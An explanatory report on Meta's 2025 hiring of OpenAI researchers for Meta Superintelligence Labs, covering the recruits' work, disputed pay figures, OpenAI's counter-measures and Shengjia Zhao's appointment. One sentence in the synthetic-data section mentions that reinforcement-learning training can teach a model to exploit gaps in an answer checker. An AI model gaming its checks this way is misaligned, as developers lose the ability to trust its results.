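# The OpenAI researchers who joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025

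## Who left OpenAI for Meta, and why was Meta recruiting?

In June and July 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, hired at least ten AI researchers from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They joined Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a new division that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced to staff on June 30. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became MSL's chief scientist in July.

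MSL took in all of Meta's existing AI work. In the June 30 memo, which Fortune obtained and printed in full, Zuckerberg wrote that the division would include the "foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab to develop the next generation of models. FAIR is Meta's fundamental AI research group, founded in 2013. The best-known recruits worked in the new lab, a small group soon known as TBD Lab. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that superintelligence has no agreed definition. The word usually means AI that would outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks. That goes further than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a similarly vague term for AI at about the human level.

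### Meta's position in the spring of 2025

Meta had its own family of large language models, called Llama, which learn from huge quantities of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Meta released the fourth generation, Llama 4, in April 2025. Fortune reported that it fell short of expectations and that critics accused Meta of publishing misleading scores on standard tests to make the models look more competitive than they were. Meta repeatedly delayed the largest model in the family, Llama 4 Behemoth, over concerns about its performance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025).

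Meta also had no reasoning model to show by June 2025. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had released its first, o1, in the fall of 2024, and Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba also had reasoning models by June. Several important Llama researchers had meanwhile left Meta for competitors.

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, reached a billion people a month, mostly through apps they already had. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025), where "superalignment" is a slip for "superintelligence", reports that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, acknowledged in a leaked internal meeting that people engaged with the assistant less than with ChatGPT, and that the separate Meta AI app had only 450,000 daily users. Meta planned to spend between $64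 billion and $72 billion on data centers for AI in 2025, compared with $28 billion of capital spending in 2023. At that rate, it would soon have more computing power than most of its rivals, but fewer people who had used such power to train a leading model.

Zuckerberg's largest step was a deal with Scale AI, a company that labels and prepares data for training AI models. In June, The Information reported, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the software company GitHub, joined as his co-leader and took charge of AI products and applied research. Wang is not a computer scientist, and Goldman thought his appointment might displease the many people at Meta who are. Zuckerberg had also tried to buy startups, including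 Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but was turned down.

### How Zuckerberg recruited

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. According to Waters (2025), in *Meta Forms 'Superintelligence Group' to Pursue Artificial General Intelligence*, Zuckerberg planned to hire about 50 engineers and researchers, including a new head of AI research, and Meta rearranged desks at its Menlo Park headquarters so the group could sit near him. He kept his own list of candidates and discussed them with senior colleagues in a WhatsApp chat named "Recruiting Party". Engadget's *Meta is reportedly forming an 'AI Superintelligence' team*, which drew on Bloomberg and the New York Times, adds that he invited people on the list to lunches and dinners at his California homes.

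Zuckerberg often made first contact himself, emailing researchers or messaging them on WhatsApp to mention their work and ask for a 15-minute call, according to Bloomberg's account as summarized in The Hans India's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s Bold AI Talent Hunt as Meta Bets Big*. Dozens of people at Google alone got such messages, and some wondered whether they were really from him. On the call, he offered high-risk research, access to Meta's computing infrastructure and a good deal of autonomy. In the memo, he similarly argued that Meta's business could support "significantly more compute than smaller labs".

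The Wall Street Journal reported that several OpenAI researchers turned Meta down, and that OpenAI offered some of them more money and wider scope to stay. Some OpenAI employees told Wired they doubted they would have as much influence at Meta as at OpenAI. The Journal also described candidates who were skeptical of Meta's AI, unsure about its internal restructuring, or worried about an apparent conflict over strategy with Yann LeCun, its longtime chief AI scientist. *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) had already argued on June 12 that money alone was unlikely to be enough.

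These doubts come mostly from unnamed people, and anyone who stayed at OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer a flattering explanation for staying. Those who left said little publicly about why. Trapit Bansal, one of the first to move, wrote on X, "Thrilled to be joining Meta! Superintelligence is now in sight" (quoted by ASL India).

### The hires in order

The first departures became public on Wednesday, June 25, 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. The Star carried Reuters' summary of the story as *Meta hires three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports* (2025). The three, called the Zurich group in this report, had worked together at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, until OpenAI recruited them in December 2024 to set up an office in Zurich, so they had been at OpenAI for only about half a year. An OpenAI spokeswoman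 confirmed to the Journal that they had left (OODA Loop, *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*). Beyer then confirmed on X that all three were joining Meta and said he would stay in Zurich.

Bansal's move followed on June 26. TechCrunch's *Meta hires key OpenAI researcher to work on AI reasoning models* attributed the news of the Meta job to a person familiar with the matter, while OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood confirmed the departure.

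Meta signed OpenAI researchers Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources in a story carried by Fortune, gave the date as Friday, June 27. The Information broke the news on Saturday, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to its dispatch in Malay Mail (2025). In a tweet that was later deleted, OpenAI engineer Cheng Lu called the departures a "huge loss" and said OpenAI's leadership should have kept the four.

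Zuckerberg confirmed most of the moves in a memo on June 30. He named eleven new hires, seven of them from OpenAI: Bansal, Yu, Bi, Zhao, Ren, and two whose moves had drawn less notice, Huiwen Chang and Ji Lin. The other four were Jack Rae and Pei Sun from Google DeepMind, Joel Pobar from Anthropic, and Johan Schalkwyk, a former Google Fellow who had been working on the voice startup Sesame. Zuckerberg did not mention the Zurich group or explain the omission, but he wrote that more people would join in the coming weeks. Goldman reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the losses to a break-in at home.

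In mid-July, Wired cited several unnamed sources in reporting that two more researchers, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, were leaving OpenAI for Meta. They had worked closely at Google and moved to OpenAI together in 2023. In its July 16 summary of the report, The Decoder wrote that their OpenAI Slack accounts were already inactive.

The table below lists the twelve researchers. The descriptions of their work come mainly from Zuckerberg's memo and OpenAI's published credits, and those for Wei and Chung also draw on press reports. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are general-purpose OpenAI models, while o1, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models.

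| Name | Work at OpenAI | Earlier employer, where known | Evidence for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas Beyer | Multimodal research; co-founded the Zurich office | Google DeepMind | Own post on X; OpenAI confirmed the departure |
| Alexander Kolesnikov | Same | Google DeepMind | Beyer's post; OpenAI confirmed the departure |
| Xiaohua Zhai | Same | Google DeepMind | Beyer's post; OpenAI confirmed the departure |
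| Trapit Bansal | Reinforcement learning; o1 and later reasoning models | Internships at Facebook, Google and Microsoft | Own post on X; June 30 memo; OpenAI confirmed the departure |
| Jiahui Yu | Led the perception team; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 | Google (Gemini) | June 30 memo |
| Shuchao Bi | Led multimodal post-training; GPT-4o voice mode, o4-mini | | June 30 memo |
| Shengjia Zhao | Led synthetic data; ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1, o3 | | June 30 memo |
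| Hongyu Ren | Led a post-training group; GPT-4o, o1, o3 | | June 30 memo |
| Huiwen Chang | GPT-4o image generation | Google Research | June 30 memo |
| Ji Lin | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3; reasoning for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser | | June 30 memo |
| Jason Wei | o1; deep research, a tool that writes research reports | Google | Wired, from unnamed sources |
| Hyung Won Chung | o1; reasoning and agents | Google | Wired, from unnamed sources |

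The usual figure of ten counts the seven OpenAI names in the memo plus the Zurich group. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* also gives ten from OpenAI, out of at least 16 new scientists and engineers in all. Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta* still gave "at least 10" in mid-July, though Wei and Chung had by then brought the list to twelve. That figure is best taken as a minimum.

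The evidence for Wei and Chung is weaker than for the rest, but TechCrunch adds some support to Wired's report. *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* later said that Zuckerberg had recruited five of the 21 researchers whom OpenAI credits as the foundation of o1. The table includes five of those researchers only if Wei and Chung are counted. The list of twelve is still incomplete, since Avi Verma also joined Meta that summer but returned to OpenAI in less than a month (The Decoder, 2025).

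### What the researchers knew how to do

The skill Meta most plainly lacked was reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the method behind o1. A language model first learns from bulk text to predict what comes next. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model reasons, follows instructions and behaves. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought is a kind of post-training in which the model receives a problem, say in mathematics or programming, and writes out intermediate steps (the chain of thought) before it answers. The training system scores the result, often by checking whether the answer is right, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of steps that led to good scores more likely. It repeats this over a very large number of problems, and nobody has to write out a solution for each one.

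OpenAI (2024) confirmed in its safety documentation for o1 that it had used "large-scale reinforcement learning" in this way, but did not describe the method in detail. Ren and two colleagues said a little more in a public talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), describing how the model had learned to break hard problems into smaller ones and correct its own errors.

A company with more hardware can also get more out of this method. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, it reported that it had increased both the computing power for this training and the amount of reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten, and still saw clear gains. Years earlier, OpenAI had found that more computation also reliably improved models in the first stage of training. Meta had tens of billions of dollars of data centers on order but no reasoning model, so people who had already run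 such training at scale were obvious recruits. The general idea was hardly secret by then, since DeepSeek and others had working versions, but the recruits could add experience of which problems to train on, how to score the answers and what goes wrong in a very large run. This is an inference from their jobs, as none of them has publicly described what they brought.

OpenAI's credits offer a partial check on Zuckerberg's descriptions of how central these researchers were, and the o1 credits support them. They list 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, including Bansal, Chung, Ren, Wei and Zhao. Yu appears further down, as a contributor. The o3 and o4-mini credits include Bansal, Bi, Lin, Ren, Yu and Zhao, but they are a single alphabetical list of several hundred people, so they don't show who did the most.

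In his memo, Zuckerberg called Chang a "co-creator" of GPT-4o's image generation, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) lists Chang and Lin among nine "research contributors", a category below both the foundational and the core researchers. Such credits are a company's own judgment and may reflect internal politics as much as work done. Still, Zuckerberg wrote the memo to excite Meta's staff, and he seems to have used "co-creator" loosely.

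Zhao led work on synthetic data for post-training. This is data generated by AI models, such as worked problems with answers a computer can check, and it is useful where human writing is scarce or expensive, as it is for reasoning. Ren ran a post-training group. Bi led post-training for multimodal models, which handle sound and pictures as well as text, and had helped create GPT-4o's voice mode. Chang's earlier research at Google included *Muse* (2023), a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. It learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and can then produce many parts of a new picture at once.

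The Zurich group's best-known work is easier to judge because they published it before joining OpenAI. Until 2020, most image-recognition programs relied on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect local patterns. Language models used transformers, which take a sequence of items and compute how each item relates to the others. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a plain transformer could handle pictures too. They cut each picture into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and fed in the sequence as if the patches were words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture 224 pixels on each side becomes 14 × 14 = 196 "words".

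After training on large collections of images, this Vision Transformer matched or beat the best convolutional networks on standard tests and took substantially less computation to train. The paper lists Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai among six equal technical contributors. The design matters for a company like Meta because the same kind of network can process both text and images, which makes it simpler to build one model for both.

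A later paper from the same three, with Basil Mustafa, dealt with how a model learns which caption belongs to which picture. The standard method compares every image with all the captions in a batch at once, so the computer has to bring all those comparisons together before it can learn from any of them. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, made each pairing a separate yes-or-no question. If x is the list of numbers for an image and y the list for a caption, the penalty for a pair is

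log(1 + exp(−z(t x·y + b))),

where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are numbers that the model learns. The penalty is small when true pairs score high and false pairs score low, and no pair has to wait for the others.

The change saved a lot of computation. Starting from an already trained image network, they used four of Google's AI chips for two days to train a model that correctly classified 84.5% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, without training on the test's own labeled examples. They also tried batches of up to a million pairs and found that about 32,000 was enough. Meta already had vision researchers, so these hires added to an existing strength, whereas it had almost no results in reasoning.

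## How much did Meta offer, and how reliable are the figures?

The figures for what Meta offered OpenAI's researchers come from executives at the two companies and from unnamed people who described offers to reporters, not from published contracts. Together they suggest that Meta offered a few people packages worth about $100 million each in total, probably with much of it in shares earned over several years. The better-known claim, that Meta offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses, rests almost entirely on one remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

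### Altman's claim and the denials

Altman said on Uncapped, his brother Jack's podcast, that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", including "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported the remarks on June 17.

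Taken literally, Altman's claim means more than $200 million in the first year and more than $500 million over four years. No other report about OpenAI staff gives figures close to these. The technology writer Siegler checked the recording for *$100M AI Signing Bonuses* and thought Altman had most likely conflated the bonus with the whole package, perhaps on purpose.

On June 26, Lucas Beyer of the Zurich group called the $100 million story "fake news" on X (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*). Beyer knew his own contract, so this is the most direct evidence about any of the recruits, but it is narrow. According to The Decoder, he denied getting a signing bonus of that size, and neither report includes a figure from him for his total pay. He also could not speak for people who signed later.

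Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, answered Altman at a staff meeting the same day, and The Verge obtained his remarks. He said Altman was "just being dishonest" in suggesting that Meta made such offers to "every single person". According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he said Meta was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that the people hired for them "do command a premium". He said of the offers, "It's not [a] sign-on bonus. It's all these different things."

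Bosworth disputed how many people got $100 million offers and how Meta would pay them. He did not deny that some offers reached that amount, and Wired reported that he had confirmed it as total compensation for some new hires. News coverage overstated his denial. For example, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) described him as rejecting a claim about "nine-figure compensation packages".

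Both men had reasons to distort the number. A very high figure made Meta look desperate, and it could make anyone with a smaller offer feel undervalued. When a commenter on X suggested that Altman had intended that, Beyer replied, "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that." Siegler said the figure could also cause resentment inside Meta, where Bosworth was addressing thousands of people on ordinary pay. The median Meta employee earned $417,400 in 2024, according to Gerut. Bosworth said Altman was exaggerating because Meta was succeeding in hiring from OpenAI.

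By August, Altman's description had moved closer to Bosworth's. He told CNBC that the "crazy intense comp" was for "a very small number of people", according to *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025). But he was now talking about the whole market, and he had a new reason to play down Meta's recruits, because he said some companies were chasing "a few shiny names" when many thousands of people could do the work.

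### What reporters found

The first press figures came out on June 10, a week before Altman spoke, when the New York Times reported packages of seven to nine figures, or from $1 million to at least $100 million. *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* (Shibu, 2025) relayed that report at the time. Altman therefore did not invent the order of magnitude. Siegler compared the June reports, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* summarized Wired's later ones.

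| Outlet and date (2025) | Figure | What it measured | Whom it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, June 10 | Seven to nine figures | Whole package | Dozens of researchers at OpenAI, Google and other companies |
| Wall Street Journal, June 22 | $100 million | Whole package | "Some people" |
| New York Times, late June | As high as $100 million | A formal offer | At least one OpenAI researcher |
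| The Information, late June | Eight figures in cash, plus eight figures a year in shares | Signing bonus and share grants | Friends of one AI researcher |
| Wired, early July | Up to $300 million | Whole package over four years | AI executives |
| Wired, early July | $100 million | First-year pay in a larger deal | Not specified |

The Information's report is the most useful for settling the argument over signing bonuses. Eight figures means at least $10 million but less than $100 million. A researcher offered $10 million in cash and $22.5 million a year in shares would have a four-year package worth $100 million, which could fit both Altman's and Bosworth's descriptions. If the report is right, Meta did offer very large signing bonuses, and Bosworth's "not a sign-on bonus" is true only of the full $100 million. The report's weakness is that the story came through a researcher whose friends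 had called in disbelief.

The details differed even within the New York Times. *In pursuit of Godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, by Isaac and Metz, reported that Meta had contacted more than 45 OpenAI researchers in June and that "some" had received formal offers. It cited two people with knowledge of the matter for an offer as high as $100 million. Another Times article from the same days, quoted by Siegler, described the 45 contacts as offers. It also called the $100 million a signing bonus in one passage and a whole package in another.

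Meta spokesperson Andy Stone disputed Wired's $300 million figure, calling such statements false and saying that people had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages "all over the place". Accounts of the Wired story also differ on whether anyone took the money. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* says Zuckerberg was hiring executives on such terms, while Siegler wrote on July 2 that everyone had apparently refused so far. The difference hardly matters for the OpenAI recruits, because *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* also says that Meta offered $300 million to none of the ten it counted.

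### How $100 million became Jiahui Yu's pay

In 2026, some reports attributed a $100 million package to Jiahui Yu, one of the four researchers whose hiring emerged in late June 2025. In at least one of those reports, the figure was only an inference. None of the 2025 figures above is linked to Yu by name.

The amount Meta offered Yu is unknown, though it may well have been large, since Yu led a team at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* lists Yu among the recruits and says two paragraphs later that some offers exceeded $100 million, so readers could easily connect the two. But concluding that Yu joined for that much requires assuming that Yu was among the few people who got such an offer, and that whoever got one accepted it. The Times knew of at least one offer that high and at least four acceptances, but did not report that anyone who accepted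 had received such an offer.

### Larger figures for people from elsewhere

Reports do name some researchers from outside OpenAI who received large offers. Bloomberg reported that Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on large AI models, $200 million over several years. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year (Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025)). Meta had reportedly started at $125 million and doubled its offer after Deitke met Zuckerberg.

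The largest and most disputed figure comes from a report, relayed by Shibu (2025), that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over several years. Tulloch reportedly turned the offer down at the time, and Meta called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to Particle News. These cases make nine-figure packages at Meta more believable, but they don't show what any particular OpenAI recruit earned.

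### What a $100 million package might actually pay

Spread evenly over four years, $100 million is $25 million a year, about 60 times the pay of Meta's median employee and close to the $25.5 million that its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, received in 2024. A recruit would not necessarily receive that amount every year. Bloomberg reported that the packages combined a signing bonus, a salary and Meta shares. The shares typically depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to vest (become the employee's property), so a person who left early might lose some of them. Meta could also tie the payout to its share price.

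The following split is an assumption for illustration and not anyone's reported contract. Suppose the researcher gets $10 million in cash on joining, a salary of $500,000 a year, and shares worth $88 million on the day of signing. The salary is slightly above the $440,000 that Fortune (2025) gave as the highest base pay for Meta's research engineers. The number of shares is fixed, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each year. After n years, the money received, in millions of dollars, is

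10 + 0.5n + 22n × r,

where r is the share price at vesting divided by the price at signing. For simplicity, r stays the same for every vesting date. The researcher sells the shares as they vest, and the amounts are before tax.

| Share price at vesting | Leaves after one year | Stays four years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% lower | $25.9 million | $73.6 million |
| Unchanged | $32.5 million | $100 million |
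| 50% higher | $43.5 million | $144 million |

The headline figure is the same in all six cases. If the shares vested over six years instead of four, a researcher who stayed four years would have about $71 million at an unchanged share price. The yearly amounts also need not be equal. If Deitke's reported deal did bring $100 million in the first year, the remaining $150 million would average $50 million a year.

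*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a look back at the hiring spree, reported that Meta's offers also included compensation for shares that recruits forfeited by leaving their old employers. That would make the gain from moving smaller than the headline figure. On the other hand, Meta shares were easier to turn into cash than OpenAI shares. Meta is publicly traded, so employees can usually sell their shares soon after they vest, while OpenAI was still private in 2025 and its staff had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. OpenAI's shares might have risen faster, however.

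### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI made counter-offers while Meta was still recruiting. Bosworth told CNBC in June that Altman had made them, which matches the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Saying so helped Bosworth, since it made Meta's offers look like the going rate.

In a Slack memo obtained by Wired, chief research officer Mark Chen told OpenAI staff that he, Altman and other leaders were working "around the clock to talk to those with offers" and were "recalibrating comp". *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) dates the memo to Saturday, June 28. But Chen promised not to keep people "at the price of fairness to others". Seven other executives added messages. One advised staff to resist "exploding offers", which expire quickly, and another warned that Meta would use OpenAI's coming week off to press people for fast decisions.

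Altman sent his own message within days. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* quotes him calling Meta's conduct "somewhat distasteful", predicting that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", and saying that Meta had failed to get its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". The last claim is hard to check without the list, but the recruits included several of o1's foundational contributors. In the same message, Altman said OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organization, "not just for people who Meta happened to target".

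The review led to bonuses in August. On the eve of GPT-5's launch, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, citing "movement in the market" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*). It went to about 1,000 people, a third of the workforce. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* put the awards at mid-single-digit millions of dollars for top researchers and hundreds of thousands for engineers, paid quarterly over two years. A $5 million award would pay $2.5 million a year, a tenth of the yearly average for a $100 million package over four years. OpenAI spread its money over many more people, as Chen's promise of fairness implied, and could not have matched Meta's largest offers this way.

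In December 2025, OpenAI also ended its rule that new employees had to work for six months before any of their shares vested. The Wall Street Journal reported the change on December 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the change should encourage new hires to take risks. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, presented it as a product of the talent war, and it probably did help with recruiting. But it gave existing staff no new reason to stay and let new hires leave sooner with some shares. OpenAI had already cut the wait from 12 months to six in April, before Meta's campaign became public. If the 12-month rule still covered the Zurich group, who joined in December 2024, they left before any of their OpenAI shares vested.

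Meta's offers may have pushed up pay at OpenAI, but total share-based pay there rose most steeply before Meta began recruiting its researchers. The Information reported that it grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion. The Journal reported that it was expected to reach $6 billion in 2025, an increase of about a third. That fits the Journal's later estimate of an average of $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, which Fortune (2026) described as about six times the average at Google when it went public, adjusted for inflation.

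Later steps also had other motives. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees ahead of a possible stock-market listing, according to two people cited in Yicai's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026). The buyback let staff sell some of their shares for cash, as Meta's staff always could, but people who had already left OpenAI could sell too.

The firmest evidence of what OpenAI pays comes from its British subsidiary's accounts for 2025. Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) reported £87.3 million in wages and about £168 million in share awards for an average of 110 employees. That is about £2.3 million per employee, more than double the year before.

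## How did Shengjia Zhao become chief scientist?

Shengjia Zhao signed with Meta on June 27, 2025, and Zuckerberg named him chief scientist of MSL four weeks later. Zuckerberg presented the title as confirming a role Zhao already had. In late August, the Financial Times reported that within days of joining Meta, Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had even signed the paperwork, and that he got the title shortly afterward. Meta replied that Zhao had been a leader of the lab from the start, which may be true but doesn't contradict the report.

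### Zhao's work before Meta

Zhao earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford University, where part of his research dealt with calibration, or whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. He joined OpenAI in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT.

Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, calls Zhao a co-author of "the original ChatGPT research paper". OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in a blog post, not a paper, so Wagner presumably means that post, which lists Zhao as a contributor. In the June 30 memo, Zuckerberg also credited him with helping to create GPT-4, GPT-4.1, o3 and all of OpenAI's "mini" models.

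The mini models, such as GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, are smaller, faster and cheaper to run than OpenAI's main models. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability. Those answers are a form of synthetic data, the field Zhao led at OpenAI, so his work on the mini models and on synthetic data may have been closely connected. OpenAI has published little about how it trained the mini models. The best public evidence of Zhao's importance at OpenAI is his place among the 21 foundational contributors to o1.

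### Why synthetic data matters for reasoning

To make a model better at algebra, a developer can have a program or another model write thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check. The first model tries each problem many times, and the checker throws out attempts with wrong answers. The developer can then train the model on the remaining solutions.

Even a model that usually fails can produce useful material this way. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts is

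1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 5% success rate and 64 attempts, that is about 96%.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, uses the scores more directly, and it needs problems of the right difficulty. In common versions, the training system compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the better ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. With eight attempts, the chance of getting a mixture is

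1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

That is about 99% when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 8% when it solves it 1% or 99% of the time. As a model improves, problems it used to learn a lot from become too easy, and the developer has to find harder ones. A team that can generate many good new problems can therefore keep the training useful for longer.

A model trained this way can still reach the right answer through faulty steps, and if the checker has gaps, training may teach the model to exploit them. Many kinds of work also have no answer that a computer can easily check, which is one reason developers still buy a great deal of human work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Mercor, Surge and Handshake, three suppliers of human-made training data and practice tasks, each had more than $1 billion in annualized revenue. It described reinforcement learning as the most important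 current way to improve AI, and data as Meta's newest advantage.

### The announcement of July 25

Zuckerberg announced the appointment on Threads, one of Meta's social networks. He wrote that Zhao had "co-founded the new lab" and had been "our lead scientist from day one", and that Meta was formalizing the role now that recruiting was going well. Wagner reported that by then, more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months.

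Zhao was to set the lab's research agenda and scientific direction, working directly with Zuckerberg and Wang, according to Investing.com's *Meta names Shengija Zhao as Chief Scientist of Superintelligence Labs* (2025). Zuckerberg credited him with pioneering "a new scaling paradigm". Zuckerberg most likely meant the approach used in o1, which improves a model through more reinforcement learning and more time to reason. If so, Zhao shares the credit with o1's 20 other foundational contributors.

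Zhao responded on X that he looked forward to building superintelligence and aligning it so that it would empower people. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. He did not explain how Meta would do this.

Little evidence from before July 25 supports Zuckerberg's "from day one" claim. In the June 30 memo, he presented Wang and Friedman as the leaders of MSL and put Zhao last in an alphabetical list of eleven new hires, without calling him a co-founder or lead scientist. Wagner also reported that Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for the group "for months", so the search must have begun before Zhao signed. He might have led the research informally while Meta considered better-known candidates, or Meta might have had him in mind all along and waited to say so.

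### The reported threat to return to OpenAI

The Financial Times story, by Hannah Murphy, Cristina Criddle and George Hammond, relied on four people familiar with the matter. Summaries of it differ in how they connect Zhao's threat to quit with the appointment. TipRanks gives only the order of events, reporting that Zhao threatened to quit within days of joining, signed employment paperwork to return to OpenAI, and "shortly after" became Meta's "chief AI scientist". The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) presents the threat as the cause, stating that Meta "responded" by giving Zhao the title.

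According to Gizmodo, Wired had also reported that Zhao tried to go back to OpenAI before Meta announced the appointment. This makes the account more credible, but the two publications' unnamed sources could be the same people, or could have heard the story from the same place.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone answered that Zhao had co-founded MSL and held a leadership role from the start. As The Decoder pointed out, that doesn't rule out Zhao having nearly left. Meta was much blunter about another part of the same story, the reported friction between Zuckerberg and Wang over how fast to pursue superintelligence, which it called "manufactured tension without basis in fact".

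Both accounts could therefore be fully true. Zhao could have led the research from his first day, grown unhappy, arranged to leave, and stayed after Meta gave him a formal title. Zuckerberg said Meta was formalizing a role that had existed without a title, which is consistent with this.

The threat could plausibly have led to the promotion. Losing one of o1's foundational contributors within weeks would have embarrassed Meta in the middle of an expensive hiring campaign, and a title would have been a cheap way to keep him. But Meta already wanted a chief scientist, and Zhao was an obvious candidate among the people it had hired. The timing doesn't settle the matter either. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) dates his signing to June 27, but he may have started work later. If he threatened to leave in early July, Meta took about three weeks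 to announce the title. If he started in mid-July, the threat and the announcement were much closer together.

The threat could also have affected only the timing of the promotion. Meta might, for example, have planned to promote Zhao in the autumn and brought the announcement forward. Neither account establishes why he wanted to leave, whether he asked for the title, or whether Meta also raised his pay. The signed papers are the most specific detail in the story and the easiest to prove, but nobody has published them.

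### Zhao, Wang and LeCun

The post filled a gap in MSL's leadership. Wang had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had no background as an AI researcher. Witman (2026) recounts in *A 44-minute call and a memo* how Wang won Zuckerberg over in April 2025. Two days after a long phone call about Meta's problems, Wang sent a memo arguing that Meta needed a small number of very good people and had to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg wanted someone who could persuade leading researchers to leave their laboratories, which is a different skill from deciding which training methods to try.

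Meta already had a famous chief scientist, LeCun, who had been there for more than a decade. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang. FAIR was part of MSL, so the division now had two chief scientists. Summaries of the Financial Times story call Zhao "chief AI scientist", the title people had long used for LeCun, but Zuckerberg's announcement made Zhao chief scientist of MSL.

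Reports differ on Zhao's place in the hierarchy. Wagner wrote that he would report to Wang, and The American Bazaar that he would work under Wang, while Investing.com described him as working directly with both Wang and Zuckerberg. These descriptions are compatible if Wang was his formal manager and Zuckerberg took a close interest in the research. The seating supports this reading. *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Sources' account of a September 2025 visit, places TBD Lab right beside the desks of Zuckerberg and other top executives, in an area that requires special badge access.

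Reporting to Wang also reveals little about a person's rank. According to 龙 in *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, Wang had more than 200 direct reports by October 2026. No manager can closely supervise that many people, so Zhao's influence would have depended much more on how far Wang and Zuckerberg followed his advice.

### The August 2025 reorganization

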